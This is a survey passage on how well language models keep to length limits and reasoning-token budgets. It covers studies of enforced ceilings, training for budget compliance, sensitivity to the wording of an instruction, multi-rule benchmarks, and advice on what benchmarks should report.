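Many services let users set a reasoning limit in the software instead of the prompt. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used such a setting to test whether longer reasoning reduces cognitive biases. The study sent 30 decision problems to several models through OpenRouter and recorded the average number of reasoning tokens at each requested ceiling:

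| Model | 0 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. The ceiling was a setting and not part of the prompt, so these overruns are not failures to follow a length instruction. Both models reasoned for more than 1,000 tokens even when the ceiling was zero, so the setting evidently wasn't enforced.

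Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its ceiling. OpenRouter passes the number directly to Anthropic's models, which accept a token limit. But the model used far fewer tokens on average than the two higher ceilings allowed, so staying under those is only weak evidence that the control works. For GPT-5.1, OpenRouter converts the number into an effort level, such as low or high, because OpenAI's reasoning models accept only levels. GPT-5.1 produced almost the same amount of reasoning under all three positive ceilings.

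The documentation also lists some Qwen models as accepting a token limit, but support varies by model, so the result for Qwen3 may not apply to other versions or hosts. A researcher who varies a thinking budget has to record how many tokens the model actually used, as Kraishan did, because three different budgets may in practice be the same condition.

Numerical budgets are also becoming less common as a setting. According to Docker's model configuration guide, *Thinking / Reasoning*, older Claude models take a token budget, while newer ones adapt their reasoning to the task and an effort level.

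### Hard problems and forced endings

On hard problems, a model may reach its output limit without answering. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks, with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. On several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the outputs reached the cap while the model was still reasoning. Of all such outputs, 94% contained a detected loop of repeated text. A loop has no natural end, so the length of these outputs does not show how much reasoning the problems required.

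Adding a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens to the prompt reduced the share of OLMo3-7B's outputs that exceeded it from 36% to 22%, but most of the other models changed much less, and OpenReason-7B got worse. Qwen3-8B did better with an instruction that gave no number and told it to briefly consider points such as inputs and edge cases instead of reasoning step by step. It ran out of tokens on 3.6% of tasks, down from 21.4%, with similar accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost at least 17 percentage points of accuracy with the same instruction, but its accuracy largely held up with the numerical budget.

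Twist and colleagues also had the software end the reasoning at a fixed point by inserting the marker that normally closes it, so the model had to answer with its remaining tokens. The best cutoff raised CodeReason-7B's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. That cutoff differed between models, and OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning.

Forcing the reasoning to end is safer than simply capping total output because it leaves room for an answer. In a separate run, Verma capped Qwen3-8B's total output at 256 tokens with reasoning on. The reasoning took up all 256, and accuracy was 8.4%.

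### Training models to follow a budget

Models can learn to keep to a thinking budget if they receive reminders and training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, trained two small reasoning models with a budget in the prompt and special tokens that mark each eighth of the budget as the model uses it up. One part of the reward during training depends on length:

length reward = max(0, 1 − c × ((budget − length) ÷ budget)²)

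The constant c is 1 for a response within the budget and 16 for one over it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens earns 0.75, one of 2,200 earns 0.84, and one of 2,500 earns 0. A response therefore loses much more by running over the budget than by stopping short of it by the same number of tokens.

Training started with a budget of 6,000 tokens, moved down to 2,000 in stages, and ended with a mixture of budgets. The table gives the share of the smaller model's (1.5 billion parameters) responses that finished within the budget on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

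| Training so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 only | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| Down to 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Down to 2,000, then mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

Training on smaller budgets also improved compliance with the 10,000-token budget, which suggests that part of the gain came from shorter reasoning in general. Wen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the budget compliant responses used. Their model's compliant responses used more of it than those of a comparable model trained without reminders. The final mixed stage reduced compliance at 2,000 tokens but raised accuracy at 10,000 tokens from 85.2% to 87.4%.

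Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a similar reminder, a trial feature for models including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The feature shows the model a running countdown of the tokens left for a long task. The budget covers reasoning, tool use and the final output. It is advisory, so a user who needs a firm limit on spending still has to set a cap.

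## How the wording of a limit and other instructions change the score

Models often meet a length limit worded one way and miss the same limit worded another way. Zhan and colleagues built WISE to measure this effect. In their tests, models hit an exact target 49.5% of the time with one wording and 28.9% with another. Compliance also tends to fall when the prompt adds other demands, but many benchmarks score all the rules together, which hides how often models missed the length limit.

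### One limit in ten wordings

WISE consists of 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, with exact targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. It changes only the sentence that states the limit, whereas IFEval++ also varies targets and tasks. Each model answers every version of a request three times, and the same program counts the words. The main results cover eleven of the thirteen models, leaving out the two Gemini models.

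The researchers tested ten wordings in two runs. The last two columns show whether the misses were too long or too short, which the paper reports only for the second run.

| Wording | Exact, first run | Exact, second run | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | – | – | – |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
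| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | – | – | – |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | – | – | – |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | – | – | – |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | – | 36.9% | 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | – | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
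| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | – | 25.2% | 40.1% | 34.6% |
| Use no word count except N | – | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |

Negative phrasing alone doesn't explain the differences, since "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" scored as well as the plain instruction. The scores do line up with how each sentence states the limit. The three sentences with "exactly N words" scored 47% to 50%, the four with "N words" but no "exactly" scored 34% to 41%, and the three that end in a bare number scored 19% to 29%. The paper doesn't test this pattern, and ten sentences that differ in several ways can't prove it.

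A further test on nine models points the same way. All three of its positive wordings contain "exactly":

- "Answer using exactly N words" scored 54.9%.
- "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" scored 48.2%.
- "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%.

Moving the number to the end therefore lowered the score by 18.2 percentage points compared with the plain instruction. But the last sentence is also longer than the first, so a better estimate of the effect of position is the 11.5-point drop relative to the second sentence, which is about as long as the last.

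Five people judged whether six of the wordings, including the plain instruction, required exactly N words, to check whether the odder ones were unclear. All five always judged that the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, yet models scored 12.2 points lower with the second. For the other four wordings, including the one with the lowest score, 90% to 95% of the judgments were that they required an exact count.

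#### Direction of the misses

With the plain instruction, answers were more often too short than too long, although the common summary is that models overshoot short targets. This could be because the model's answers are short by default, as many of the questions need only a word or two. For example, "Jupiter" answers the question about the largest planet, so the model has to add four words to reach five.

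The wording changed the direction of the misses as well as their number. When told to avoid any number of words other than N, models wrote too many words more often than too few. When they missed, they were off by about four words on average, compared with 1.4 for the plain instruction. With "Use no word count except N", 9.3% of answers had two words or fewer, up from 0.5%.

#### Results for each model

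The table gives exact-match rates from the second run for four of the wordings.

| Model | Exactly N words | No length other than N words | Avoid any number other than N | No word count except N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 67.0% | 78.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 62.3% | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.3% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 54.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
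| GPT-4o mini | 55.0% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7% | 36.0% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7% | 32.7% | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.0% | 20.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 34.0% | 33.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 27.0% | 21.0% | 12.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Small | 23.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The hardest wording differs between models. The "avoid" wording in the third column barely lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score but reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's to nearly zero. Haiku may sometimes have read that wording as a ban on the required number itself. In one case, it answered the plain instruction with the five-word sentence "Jupiter is the largest planet." but added "here" to make six words when told to avoid any number other than five.

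The loss from moving the number to the end also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 80.7% to 35.7%, while the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by less than two points.

The wording also affects which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads. Between those two wordings, 24.1% of model pairs swap places, leaving out ties. Many of the scores are close, so some pairs swap even when the wording stays the same. With the plain instruction, 5 of the 55 pairs (9.1%) swapped between the two runs. The 24.1% is well above that rate, but the 7.4% for "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" is not.

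#### A range instead of an exact target

Wording matters less when the limit is easier to meet. When asked for 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 85.8% with a direct prohibition and 80.6% with an instruction to avoid other lengths. When asked for an exact number of words, the same models complied 47% of the time with the plain instruction but only 23% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

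The averages again combine models with very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the range at least 98.7% of the time with all three wordings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 73.7% to 49.3%.

#### Limits of the evidence

WISE tests only very short English answers, where missing the limit by one word is a failure, so it doesn't show whether wording matters as much for a maximum of 500 words. It also counts words by splitting at spaces, so a different word counter would change some results. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning turned off, which prevented it from drafting and counting before it answered.

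A model's score can also vary between runs. With the plain instruction, DeepSeek Chat's exact-match rate was 36.3%, 34.0% and 49.3% in three runs. Zhan and colleagues accessed the model through a general name that DeepSeek can reassign to a new version, which may explain the jump.

### The same range with more to cover

A prompt can also make a limit harder to keep by suggesting more content. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* asked models to critique 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum in 50 to 150 words each. A second prompt set the same range but listed aspects of a photograph to consider. The table shows the share of critiques within the range.

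| Model | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 86.8% | 33.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 46.6% | 22.1% |

The paper's average compliance rates, 80.1% without the list and 63.3% with it, aren't directly comparable because only the first includes GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The seven models that received both prompts averaged 74.4% without the list, so adding it lowered their compliance by about 11 points, not 17. Every response that missed the limit was too long, which makes sense if the models tried to cover everything on the list.

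LLaVA-1.6's improvement probably doesn't reflect better control of length. About 92% of its critiques ended without closing punctuation under both prompts, which suggests that the 200-token cap cut them off. Whether such a critique exceeded 150 words depended largely on how many words fit into 200 tokens.

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far better here than in WISE, where they hit exact targets 64% and 37% of the time. A range 100 words wide allows errors that an exact target doesn't. Kimi K2.6's perfect score is rounded up, since its longest critique had 152 words.

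### A length limit among many rules

Many prompts contain several rules, and benchmarks often report how many responses follow all of them. That figure falls as rules are added, even if each rule is as easy as before, just as the requirement to pass all ten versions lowers scores in IFEval++.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present: a word range, a number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

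| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

This drop is steeper than the longer list alone would cause. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, about 77% of its essays would have followed all 40, instead of 24%.

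Eliav doesn't report how often the essays met the word range. The collapse by 80 rules also appears when only the five fixed rules are counted, so the vocabulary rules weren't the only ones to fail. But any of the five could be responsible, so the result isn't evidence that models ignore a word range when given 80 rules.

#### Scores for the length rules alone

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reports compliance with each rule separately. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, received prompts with 1 to 12 rules of 36 kinds. When the only rule set the number of sentences, the models followed it in 100% of responses after rounding, compared with 54% across all prompts that included that rule. For the number of paragraphs, compliance fell from 100% to 40%. Compliance with vocabulary rules fell less. For a ban on a particular word, it went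 from 98% to 90%.

Vasileva attributes the faster decline in compliance with rules like these to the need to track them throughout a response, whereas a banned word requires no counting. Refusals and unfinished answers may also lower the rates, since either can fail a sentence count regardless of how well the model counts. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. Some reasoning models used up their output tokens before finishing, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its output cap rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

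One length error can also break several rules. Sentence-count failures tended to coincide with acrostic failures, because both rules depend on how many sentences the model writes. A score based on whether a response follows every rule counts this as one failure, but an average over individual rules counts it twice.

#### Rules that conflict

A benchmark with many rules has to make sure that a response can satisfy them all. Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of random combinations of four rules and 98% of combinations of twelve. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) sets the numbers so that the limits fit together. For example, if a prompt asks for three paragraphs, its word limit must allow at least 30 words. The paper's program also checks sentence length, number of sentences and number of words against one another.

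*When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which combines up to ten of IFEval's instructions in one prompt, found that an LLM judge gave higher scores than a program, especially when the prompt contained many instructions. Scoring with a judge could therefore hide part of the decline in performance as instructions are added.

### Length rules in business writing

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, which tests whether models follow rules that a company might set for its marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and staff memos. Each of its 4,000 prompts has 1 to 20 rules from a pool of 21. Three of the 21 rules concern length, and the table shows how often seven models met them.

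| Model | Sentences of at most 25 words | Paragraphs of 2 to 4 sentences | Body of 2 to 3 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.9% | 87.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.9% | 88.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% | 62.1% | 99.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99.8% | 90.6% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 99.6% | 87.4% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.8% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.9% | 81.6% | 84.8% |

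The near-perfect scores for sentence length are weak evidence that models can control it. MOSAIC counts a response as compliant if at least half of its sentences keep to the limit, so a response with ten sentences still passes a 25-word limit if four of them are longer.

Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the best at limiting the number of paragraphs and the worst at keeping them short, while Mixtral was the worst at the first and the best at the second. But for at least five of the seven models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responses that met one paragraph rule were more likely to meet the other, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.78, so the difference in rankings doesn't show that the rules conflict. Together, the three rules allow at most 12 sentences and 300 words, although none of them sets a total.

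MOSAIC's paragraph counter splits the text at every line break, so it counts each list item as a paragraph. Another MOSAIC rule requires the body to be a list. A response can fully satisfy both this rule and the paragraph limit only if its list has two or three items, which few readers would infer from the prompt.

#### Position in the list

Purpura and colleagues also found that most models were better at following rules near the beginning of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. These results cover all 21 rules, not just those about length. They also don't separate the effect of a rule's position from the effect of the number of rules, because only a long list has a 15th rule. Vasileva shuffled the rules and found almost no link between a rule's position and whether models followed it.

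Where the list appears in the prompt can matter too. In Eliav's tests with 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with individual rules by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7.

### What a benchmark should report

A score from a single wording is incomplete, because the same model may do much better or worse with another. Zhan and colleagues recommend also reporting the average over several wordings, the lowest score, the gap between the best and worst, whether misses were too long or too short, and how stable the ranking is. For exact targets, the six wordings in the first run gave an average of 42.5% and a lowest score of 28.9%. The six in the second run gave 32.0% and 18.7% with the same models, tasks and targets, so these figures mean little without the list of wordings.

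A benchmark's wordings should also reflect how people write. A user is much more likely to ask for "exactly eight words" than to write "Use no word count except 8". An average that gives both the same weight measures sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't estimate how often users get the length they ask for. To estimate that, a benchmark could take its wordings from real prompts and report the unusual ones separately.

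Running the same wording twice would show how much scores and rankings change by chance. For prompts with many rules, benchmarks should score the length limit separately at each number of rules, as well as scoring all the rules together. They should also report refusals and answers cut off by the output cap separately, since better counting by the model would not fix either.
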